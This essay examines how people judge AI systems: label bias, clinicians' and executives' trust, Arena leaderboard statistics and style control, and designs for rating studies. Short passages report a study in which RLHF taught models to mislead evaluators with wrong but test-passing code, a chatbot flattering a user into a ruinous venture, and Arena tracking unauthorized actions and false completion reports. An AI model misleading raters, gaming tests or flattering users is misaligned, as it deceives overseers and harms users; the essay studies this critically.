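The penalty seems to fade where almost everyone uses AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Almost 98% of them used AI to write code. The AI label had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author, and the data rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. But the label was part of a short message above the code, and the researchers didn't check how many engineers had noticed it.

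The same engineers did mark down identical code when it was labeled as a junior colleague's work. Labels can bias experts' judgments of work in front of them, even when no machine is involved.

Doctors also sometimes reject correct diagnoses from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for early cancer in the esophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust them. Experience protected radiologists from bad suggestions, but it may make other specialists too quick to reject good ones.

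But caution toward a machine can be reasonable rather than a sign of aversion. Developers in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) looked up to 60% longer at complex code when it was labeled as written by a language model. The extra time is justified if model-written code contains more hidden errors than a colleague's.

### What a bond could add

The closest evidence on how liking AI affects people's judgment of it comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people were asked to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with a favorable view of AI missed more of the errors. Skeptics wrongly rejected more of the correct figures but were more accurate overall.

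This fits the idea that fondness makes errors harder to notice, but suspicious participants had an advantage because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure 43%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, rejecting everything would be wrong 95% of the time. The researchers also measured attitudes instead of assigning them, and a good opinion of automation differs from emotional attachment to a particular model.

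Attachment therefore isn't needed to explain the main errors that doctors and programmers made. People anchor even on a bare number, experienced physicians defer more when they see the answer first, and outside experts overestimated the benefits of tools they weren't using. A bond could still make these errors worse. A doctor who has confided in the same assistant for two years might stop searching sooner, or explain away contrary signs more often. A programmer who enjoys an assistant's company might remember its successes better than the hours she spent repairing its code. Dislike could make either of them underrate a good model.

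To test whether attachment changes how professionals judge a model, researchers would need to give them the same advice and randomly vary only their bond with the model. Physicians could spend a month talking about everyday matters with either a relationship-seeking assistant or an impersonal one, much as participants did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Both groups would then get identical, prewritten advice on a set of cases, some of it wrong, under their own assistant's name. They would estimate how much of the advice was right before learning the answers. The difference between the groups' estimates would show whether the bond had made the assistant seem more capable, and records of which test results they opened would show whether it had led them to stop searching sooner.

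Half of each group should get the advice under an unfamiliar model's name. If the bond matters, it should affect trust in the familiar assistant more than trust in the unfamiliar one. A month of friendly conversation might instead make people more favorable to AI in general, in which case they would trust the advice more under either name.

Such a trial would need about 250 physicians, more than five times as many as took part in either the trial in Pakistan or Chanda's study. That would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if physicians with the impersonal assistant give up a right answer for a wrong one 35% of the time, as Chanda's did, and the bond raises this to 45%. The estimate also assumes six such decisions per physician and a correlation of 0.2 (a guess) between one physician's decisions.

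## Executives and the gap between a demonstration and the work

The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI was helping them even though they did the work themselves. Chief executives see far less of the work. On 24 May 2026 Aaron Levie, who runs the document-management company Box, wrote on X that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis". His reason was that they are "sufficiently distant from the last mile of work" that people still have to do to get value from AI (Angelo, 2026, *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from ‘AI psychosis’*). When executives try AI they see the "happy path", where nothing goes wrong, and often overlook the next 10 or 20 things that have to happen.

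In medicine, psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and "AI psychosis" usually refers to delusions like Allan Brooks's. Levie used the phrase for executives' overconfidence, which is much milder, and blamed it on their position in the company. He didn't suggest that they were fond of their chatbots.

Levie also included himself. In a later interview, which CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering* summarizes, he recalled thinking at first that AI would "just automate everything". He stopped believing this after perhaps a couple of weeks, once he had dealt with the bugs and the reviewing, but he says the feeling comes back whenever a new model arrives.

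### The prototype and the product

Levie's main example is an executive who has a chatbot write software and shows off an "awesome product prototype". Futurism quotes Levie's reply that the executive "didn't have to review the code before it went into production" or fix the problems in it. A prototype only has to work for its builder, on examples he chose. Before customers can use it, engineers must read the code, try unusual inputs, protect customers' data and repair whatever breaks. Levie makes the same point about contracts. A model can draft one in a minute, but someone still has to check every term before it goes to the other party.

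Suppose an AI gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and an executive watches it do one step. He will probably see a success, and he may correctly conclude that the AI rarely fails at that step. He then has no calibration gap on the step, but he is mistaken if he applies the same estimate to the whole job. If errors are independent and nobody fixes them along the way, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for twenty steps it is about 36%.

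Levie goes further in Platformer's *The best argument I've heard for why AI won't take your job*, where he says that generated text or code is the first 80% of a professional's job and that all the value is in the last 20%. "All" is surely too strong, since people have long paid for first drafts. The view is also convenient for Levie, because companies like Box traditionally charge for each employee who uses their software and would lose money if AI replaced those employees. But TechSpot describes him as a regular AI evangelist who also invests in AI companies.

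### Whether people closer to the work judge better

Levie advises executives to use AI "a *ton*" until they see where people are still needed. If distance from the work causes their overconfidence, as he explains it, doing more real work with AI should make their assessments more accurate, whereas a bond that grows with use should make them less accurate.

Researchers could ask a group of executives to each build a prototype, then randomly assign half of them to review and repair the code. All the executives would then estimate how many of 50 similar prototypes engineers could release without major changes. If Levie is right, those who had repaired code would give more accurate estimates.

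The evidence so far is less direct. Angelo supports Levie with a survey by the AI company Rev in which heavy users ran into three times as many hallucinations (false statements by a model) as other users. But people who use AI more will see more errors even if the error rate is the same for everyone. A user who asks ten times as many questions and finds three times as many errors has a lower error rate.

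*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations by the consulting firm McKinsey, fits Levie's account better. Among midlevel managers and staff without management duties, 47% reported a harm from using AI at work, such as mental fatigue or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. Executives do seem to encounter fewer of these problems, but about eight in ten people said AI had improved their own productivity, with little difference between levels.

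*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research that compared managers' and workers' opinions of AI with their companies' productivity. Managers were consistently optimistic about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors. Their optimism was not significantly related to productivity, but employees' comments about AI on the review site Glassdoor were strongly related to it.

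This doesn't necessarily mean that workers know better than managers whether the tools are any good. If nearly all managers sound optimistic, we can't use their tone to tell productive companies from unproductive ones. The workers' most critical comments were also about losing their jobs, not the quality of the tools, and Ma thinks their hostility lowers productivity.

### How much executives use AI

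Executives don't appear to use AI heavily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours per working week. Of those surveyed, 28% didn't use it at all, and another 41% used it for no more than an hour.

American executives averaged 1.7 hours of AI use a week, and American employees, surveyed separately, averaged 1.8. Yotzov and colleagues call the two figures "about the same", but Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They’re hardly using it themselves*, presents them as bosses using AI less than their workers. The questions also differed. Executives picked a range of hours for a typical week, while employees reported their use of generative AI in the previous week. In Britain the gap was wider,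 with executives averaging 1.4 hours and employees about two.

If executives are more overconfident than their staff, attachment from heavier use is therefore unlikely to be the general explanation. Executives could still be attached, though. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to their chatbot for only 25 to 50 minutes a week, and the relationship-seeking versions still made them more attached. The survey average could also hide a few devoted users, since 7% of executives used AI for more than five hours a week.

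The survey provides little evidence about the people Levie had in mind, because about 14% of respondents in the British panel were chief executives and 64% were finance chiefs, and most worked outside the technology industry. In both Britain and the United States, chief executives used AI more than the other respondents.

These executives don't seem especially overconfident, either. They expected AI to raise their companies' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, and 60% expected no effect. American executives expected 2.3%, while American employees expected 0.9%. According to Zillman, Bloom said the difference could mean that bosses have "drunk the Kool Aid" or that employees "don't see the full picture", and he leans toward the second explanation. He described an executive who heard his employees discuss how AI could make their work more efficient, and wondered whether to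 get rid of the employee or reshape the whole division.

Executives may know things their workers don't, but Bloom's example is about what a company will do with AI, not how well the AI works. An executive could correctly predict the next round of layoffs and still be wrong about whether the model can do the laid-off workers' jobs.

Yotzov and colleagues trust executives' forecasts partly because their earlier forecasts of sales and employment tracked what happened. But the relationship is loose. When one executive forecast sales growth ten percentage points higher than another did, the first company's sales typically grew by only about five points more. Executives also have far more experience to draw on when they forecast sales than when they forecast the effects of AI.

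### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

An experiment suggests that consulting a chatbot once can make executives more confident and less accurate. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, *Harvard Business Review*, 2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Participants first saw a chart of the recent price (Çelebi, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, 2025). After making a forecast, they consulted either ChatGPT or their peers, then forecast again.

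Participants who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to their peers became more conservative and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on historical trends, which for Nvidia had been steeply upward, and that participants trusted its answers too much. They also suggest that ChatGPT lacks the emotional caution a person might feel about a soaring share price, and that group discussion restrains extreme views.

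The evidence that ChatGPT made executives more optimistic is stronger than the evidence that it made them less accurate. Everyone forecast the same share, so one price movement determined which group was more accurate. Suppose the price is $100, and the ChatGPT group forecasts $105 on average and the peer group $98. If the price falls to $96, the peer group is closer, but if it rises to $110, the ChatGPT group is closer with the same forecast. To find out whether ChatGPT generally makes executives worse at forecasting, researchers would need to compare forecasts for many shares over many periods.

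Other research also suggests that language models make optimistic forecasts about shares. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) had GPT-4 forecast the next month's return in 9,959 cases. Its average forecast was 2.2%, which compounds to about 30% a year.

But executives were overconfident about markets long before they had chatbots. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* cites earlier surveys that used a standard test, in which executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual market return 80% of the time. Their ranges contained it only 36% of the time. GPT-4's ranges were much better calibrated, so an executive who asks a model for a range as well as a single forecast might end up less confident.

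Attachment is unlikely to explain the results of the Nvidia experiment because participants consulted ChatGPT only briefly. They also weren't judging ChatGPT's ability, although they must have thought its view of Nvidia had some value. The experiment doesn't support Levie's explanation either, because forecasting a share price leaves no remaining work for someone else to finish.

### A startup with a chatbot called Eva

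There is only anecdotal evidence that a bond with a chatbot has shaped a business decision. The clearest case is Dennis Biesma, an IT consultant from Amsterdam who started using ChatGPT in 2024 and talked to a character he called Eva, often after his wife had gone to bed. index.vn reports that Eva convinced him she was conscious and that they should found a company together. He stopped taking other work and hired developers at €120 an hour. He believed the startup could capture 10% of the global market.

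112.ua's *A €100,000 Investment in an AI Chatbot Startup Landed This IT Consultant* reports that Biesma put €100,000 into an AI chatbot startup, his marriage broke down and he was hospitalized. He plainly overrated the business plan, and he was probably attached to the chatbot, Eva, since he talked to it every night and wanted to start a company with it. But he also said that Eva "always agrees" and "constantly praises" him, and flattery can raise people's confidence without any attachment. He may also have been ill by the time he spent the money.

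Biesma wasn't running a large company. He was spending his own money and had no board or finance department to stop him. His story, which comes from his own account, shows at most that attachment to a language model may contribute to a ruinous business judgment. It isn't evidence that this is common among executives or investors.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Executives who praise AI in public may not believe what they say, because those who have spent heavily on it have to justify the expense. Ma argues that managers of listed companies feel pressure to show a quick return, and that cutting jobs is a fast way to produce one. Some of the companies he and his colleagues studied had begun layoffs before investing in AI, to free up money for it.

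Angelo describes a study by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported job cuts, whether or not the technology was producing returns. Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, and an executive who does this may have an accurate opinion of AI.

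Investors don't reliably reward companies for announcing AI layoffs. Ma and his colleagues found that the average share-price reaction was close to zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. This only slightly weakens the case that incentives explain the announcements, because executives may expect a reward that doesn't come, or may want to please their board or avoid seeming behind the times.

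Comparing what executives tell investors with what they tell researchers can help separate belief from salesmanship. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to classify sentences about productivity from about 490,000 earnings calls between 2000 and 2025. Of the sentences that also mentioned AI, 95% described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the others. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which central banks helped run, executives were not speaking to investors, and 89% said AI had not affected their company's productivity over the past three years.

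Incentives probably explain part of this contrast, and timing explains another part. About 95% of the AI sentences in the earnings calls were about the future, and the executives in the survey also expected larger gains later. An executive can therefore honestly tell a researcher that AI has done nothing yet and tell investors that it soon will. The earnings calls also cover only listed companies, while the survey includes many smaller ones.

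### Profits, productivity and jobs

Results from the same period look modest compared with what executives say about AI. Fortune cites a *Financial Times* analysis that found 374 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mentioned AI on earnings calls between September 2024 and 2025. Most described its effects as entirely positive. But in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey from May and June 2026, only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant.

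The 37% figure is itself an opinion, because nobody knows what a company would have earned without AI. It also doesn't measure the models' ability. A company can have an excellent model and gain nothing from it because staff can't access the right data, or because the time saved in one department is lost waiting for another.

National statistics are an even less direct measure of what the models can do. The St. Louis Fed reports that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital don't explain, grew by only 0.07% in the United States over the year to March 2026. Many companies had barely begun to use AI by then. That same month, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful effect on the economy as a whole, but gains of about 30% in two areas, including software development (Fortune, 2026). An executive at a software company who reported large gains could have been right,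 even though the national figures hardly moved.

A better comparison uses two answers from the same executives. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance executives how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, from which they calculated

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

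For example, if AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and cut its workforce by 0.5%, the implied growth would be 1.5%. Implied growth averaged 0.6% across the companies. The executives' direct estimates were about three times as high, averaging 1.7% at small companies and 2.1% at large ones.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements, such as better service that customers haven't yet paid for. They note that the direct estimates for 2025 closely match the implied growth for 2026. But the 2026 figures were forecasts the same executives made around the end of 2025, so the match shows only that they expected revenue to catch up. The executives could also have overestimated the gains, as METR's developers did. The actual revenue figures for 2026 should help settle this.

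In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that only 14% saw such a reduction. Still, 39% expected cuts in the following year.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar mistake. Angelo quotes him as saying that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by 2026, and was "delighted to be wrong". Altman almost certainly knew what the models could do. But a forecast of job losses also depends on how quickly companies reorganize and whether cheaper work creates more demand for it, so it can be wrong even if the forecaster judged the models correctly.

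### Why claims about ability need dates

Models improve so quickly that the same estimate can be too high one year and too low the next. Suppose an executive said in June 2025 that AI could resolve 70% of his company's customer complaints, when a test would have shown 50%, a calibration gap of 20 points. If a new model resolves 80% in June 2026 and he still says 70%, he now underestimates AI by 10 points. The new model doesn't make his 2025 statement correct, because that statement was about what AI could do then. If he had predicted in 2025 that AI would resolve 70% within a year, he would have been right, and anyone who called him deluded at the time would have been too hasty.

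The prototype example is also becoming dated. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision. This suggests that some companies now expect to turn prototypes into usable products. But some of them may have underestimated the work that remains after the prototype, since deciding not to buy a product is much easier than maintaining a replacement for years. Levie, whose company sells the kind of software that such projects might replace, told Platformer that he had approved no project to replace Box's existing business software with software built by coding agents.

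Levie thinks that judgments of AI go out of date quickly. He told CXOTalk that a company should retry almost any failed AI project after six months. The day before the interview, Box had found that Anthropic's Fable model could do something that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could not. If an executive had tested only Opus 4.8 and concluded that AI couldn't do the task, that conclusion would have been out of date once Fable came out. Distance from the work can therefore also make executives too pessimistic, especially if they tried an early model, found it disappointing and never tried a newer one.

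## Human ratings: what they reward and how to correct them

The best-known public leaderboard for comparing language models is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or call a tie. By 2025 people were using the scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, according to Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

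The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible don't count. Most voters therefore have little chance to favor a model out of attachment, so the Arena is a good place to see what else voters reward.

### How votes become scores

Ranking models by their average win rate would favor those that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one number and assumes that the difference between two numbers determines how often one model beats the other:

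log-odds that A beats B = ability A − ability B

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If A wins 60% of the time, its odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and its log-odds are 0.405. A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the predicted log-odds for A against C are 0.81, which is a win rate of 69%, even if no one has compared the two directly. The published scores use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points.

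"Ability" in this equation means only a model's tendency to win votes. This differs from measured ability because someone who votes on a tax answer may not know whether it is right.

### Separating style from everything else

In 2024 the group that then ran the Arena introduced a correction for presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it works, which is to add a term to the equation:

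log-odds that A beats B = (ability A − ability B) + *g* × (style A − style B)

The coefficient *g* is the amount that a one-unit advantage in style adds to the log-odds of winning. Fitting the model to the votes gives estimates of both *g* and the abilities. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, so the left side is 0.405, and A's longer and neater answers contribute 0.25 to that total. The remaining 0.155 corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, so style accounts for more than half of A's lead.

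LMSYS measured an answer's style by its length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. To compare two answers, it divided the difference in each feature by the sum, because 20 extra tokens (words or word fragments) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that the coefficients could be compared.

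In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone, with a language model labeling the tone of each answer.

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
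| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length has a far larger effect than anything else in the table. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual after rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally able opponent. In 2024 the correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

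The evidence on tone is weaker than it looks. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this is a raw win rate, and enthusiastic answers may also have been longer or come from better models. Once the equation accounts for both, tone explains little. Arena writes that a positive tone keeps a "strong positive effect" even without the formatting features in the equation. But the coefficient for a very positive tone in that version is only 0.042, about a sixth of the usual coefficient for length. That version also leaves out length, so the coefficient for tone may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. A small effect of tone would fit the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, in which a warmer manner raised perceived competence only slightly.

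### Merit that the correction removes

Longer answers can be better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. If voters choose such answers because they are right, the regression still attributes the votes to length, because it includes a measure of length but not of accuracy. The adjusted score of a model that shows its working is then lower than it should be.

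Clear presentation can also be a merit. A recipe is easier to cook from as a numbered list than as a dense paragraph. Whether to apply style control therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A company choosing a model to write for its customers should probably look at the uncorrected score too, because its customers will see the style as well as the content.

Style control also doesn't correct for anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery, false confidence or an invented reference. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers and found that they preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Style control could correct for the shortness, but it can't penalize the factual errors.

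### Llama 4's special entry

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it promoted the Maverick model's second place on the Arena leaderboard. But the ranked version was what Meta called an "experimental chat version", not the one people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the ranked version's head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

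With style control, the special entry fell from second place to fifth. The ordinary version, which LMArena added a few days later, ranked 32nd. If the two versions were otherwise about equally capable, style control removed only a small part of the advantage Meta gained by tuning for votes. Some of the rest may have come from habits that style control did not adjust for.

The 32nd place doesn't prove that the ordinary Maverick was a bad model, though. Neighboring models often had nearly the same score, and the same ranking put the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of standard tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, but it did very badly on another test that asks about long stories. A buyer would have learned more from these tests than from either of Maverick's places on the Arena.

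Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. It said their quality was uneven because services were still setting them up. According to The Decoder, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Picking the best of 27

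*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on data from about 2 million battles, found that Meta had also tested at least 27 private variants on the Arena in the run-up to the release. Companies could withdraw the scores they didn't like. This inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If each variant's score has a standard error of 5 points, the luckiest of 27 will on average be about 10 points too high.

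Companies that enter many models also receive many voters' prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They see a risk of overfitting, where models improve on the Arena without improving in general. The experiment doesn't establish that, since training on real users' prompts might also make a model more useful to real users. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

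Arena has since adopted part of what they wanted. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the version it will release publicly. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. The score of any model tested before release stays "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. New votes correct for luck, because a variant that was lucky in its first thousand votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the next thousand. They don't correct for tuning, since a model tuned to write what voters like will keep winning.

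Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit of about three private variants at a time and a ban on hiding any scores. Arena still lets companies test several variants and gives them the results privately.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many smaller corrections. Arena discards votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its name (less than 4% of votes) and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. In May 2026 it began correcting for voters' tendency, in one kind of battle, to choose the answer on the left. In August 2025 it left style control off its web search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there. Arena has published its ranking code, so outsiders can check the calculations. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that also uses style control.

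### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Ratings also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model to produce more of the answers that human raters score highly. If raters can't always tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the model can improve its score by becoming either more accurate or more persuasive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested which of these happens. A model answered questions about long texts and wrote programs, both before and after RLHF. People had only a few minutes to judge each answer, and the paper compared their judgments with the correct answers. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was not right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

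The programs show how this can happen without anyone intending it. The trained model wrote code that was partly wrong but passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. The code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods, whereas earlier studies of this problem used rewards designed to be easy to cheat.

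These models were from 2024 or earlier, and evaluators with an hour for each program would surely have caught more of the errors. The actual evaluators didn't need to like the model to be misled by it.

Developers have since relied more on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. This removes the rater who might be persuaded, but it only works for tasks with checkable results, and an incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests, much as incorrect answers fooled Wen's evaluators. Developers can also have a language model do the rating, but that doesn't solve the problem of style, because *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model had been trained.

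Arena has started to measure what users do as well as what they prefer. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on real tasks by signals such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which covers failures such as taking unauthorized actions and falsely reporting that a task is finished.

Signals like these can be misleading too. One of them, "steerability", originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. The more mistakes a model made, the more chances it had to score, so a model that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 to cover every turn that can be judged.

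### A rating protocol

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new assistant is more capable than its old one, and whether raters' fondness for either affects the result. The Arena's experience and the experiments in earlier sections suggest how to set up the ratings.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, labeling the source lowered a language model's result by about seven points. The company should also put the two answers in random order, given the Arena's problem with the left-hand side.

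Accuracy and liking need separate questions. A rater might first estimate the probability that the answer is correct, then say how much she enjoyed reading it. Kirk and colleagues found that people can like a model more without finding it more helpful, and a single overall score would have mixed the two. But asking separately may not be enough. When Wu and Aji had different qualities scored separately, language models became better evaluators, particularly of factual accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly.

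That is one reason to mix in questions with known answers that raters can't pick out. The other is that a calibration gap can't be calculated without them. The questions should resemble the messages users send, because two standard tests missed most of the drop in accuracy in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues retrained. They also need replacing from time to time, or developers may train on them.

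Raters should have the time and tools to open an answer's sources and run its code. Paying them by the hour helps, since a rater paid per answer loses money whenever she checks one. Citations alone don't replace checking. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues usually gave up a correct diagnosis when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one. The company could also have some raters work without checking anything. Their estimates would be less informative about the model but would better show what ordinary users are likely to believe.

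The same people should rate the model over several sessions, with new questions each time, because the appeal of a relationship-seeking model fades after the first session.

A week or so before the first session, the company should ask raters which models they use, how often, whether they turn to any of them for comfort, and how upset they would be to lose one. Asking during the session might influence the ratings. The company should ask separately whether raters need a model for their work.

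Finally, the company should report its results separately for attached and unattached raters. Suppose unattached raters choose the old assistant 50% of the time and attached raters 65%. A panel in which 20% are attached will choose it 53% of the time. If the company recruits from a fan forum and 60% are attached, the figure rises to 59%, although neither the assistants nor anyone's opinion of them has changed. The company should still keep the attached raters' votes, because they are customers too, and after hundreds of hours with the old assistant they may know things about it that others don't.

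### The warm-and-wrong test

A blind panel with known answers can't show why raters overestimate a model. To test whether a warm manner is the cause, researchers can write each answer in four versions, combining right or wrong content with warm or neutral wording. Each rater sees only one version of any answer and judges whether it is correct. The warm and neutral versions should be equally long, because length strongly sways voters, and someone else should check that the rewriting hasn't changed any facts or removed any expressions of doubt.

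The following figures are invented to show how the analysis works.

| | Neutral wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 45% |
| Sensitivity | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Criterion | −0.16 | −0.52 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that every answer gives the rater an impression of correctness, and that she accepts the answer if the impression is strong enough. It also assumes that the strength of the impression follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones. The curves overlap, but right answers make a stronger impression on average.

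*Sensitivity* is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations:

sensitivity = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. For example, z(80%) is 0.842 because 80% of the curve lies below that point, and z(30%) is −0.524. With neutral wording, sensitivity is therefore 0.842 + 0.524, or 1.37, compared with zero for a rater who is guessing.

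The *criterion* measures how strong an impression the rater demands:

criterion = −½ × [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

When a rater's criterion is zero, she accepts wrong answers as often as she rejects right ones. A negative criterion means she is lenient, and a positive one means she is strict.

In the example, warm wording hardly changes sensitivity, from 1.37 to 1.30, but it moves the criterion from −0.16 to −0.52. Raters can tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, but they accept both more readily. If warmth instead made errors harder to notice, raters might still accept 80% of right answers but 45% of wrong ones, and sensitivity would fall to 0.97. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations had an effect similar to the first one.

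Lenient raters may judge answers more accurately if they know what share of them is wrong. Raters who can't spot the errors need sources and more time instead.

Leniency toward warm wording can make ratings more accurate when most of a model's answers are right. If only half are right, raters accept 55% of the answers with neutral wording and 66.5% with warm wording, so the calibration gap grows from 5 points to 16.5. But if 90% are right, they accept 75% with neutral wording and about 84% with warm wording. They underestimate the model in both cases, but by less when it is warm, and the share of answers they judge correctly rises from 79% to about 85%. Whether that improvement is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong answers they accept would do, which could be far more in a hospital than in a quiz.

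This test is about warmth, but researchers can also use it to study attachment by running it with attached and unattached raters. If warm wording makes both groups more lenient by the same amount, the wording is enough to explain the effect. If attached raters accept more wrong answers from their own assistant in either wording, but not from an unfamiliar one, attachment is a better explanation.

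To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 45%, a study would need about 160 judgments of wrong answers in each wording, assuming the judgments are independent. To have the same chance of detecting that warmth has a 15-point larger effect on attached raters than on others, it would need about 320 in each of the four combinations of rater and wording, four times as many in total. If a company adds a question about attachment to an ordinary rating panel, finds no difference and concludes that attachment doesn't matter, it may have had too few raters to detect a difference.

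### When raters recognize the voice

Someone who has talked to an assistant every day for a year may recognize its style from the first sentence, even when its name is hidden. Her attachment can then affect a comparison that is supposed to be blind. The developer of the voting site for GPT-4o and GPT-5 removed formatting for this reason.

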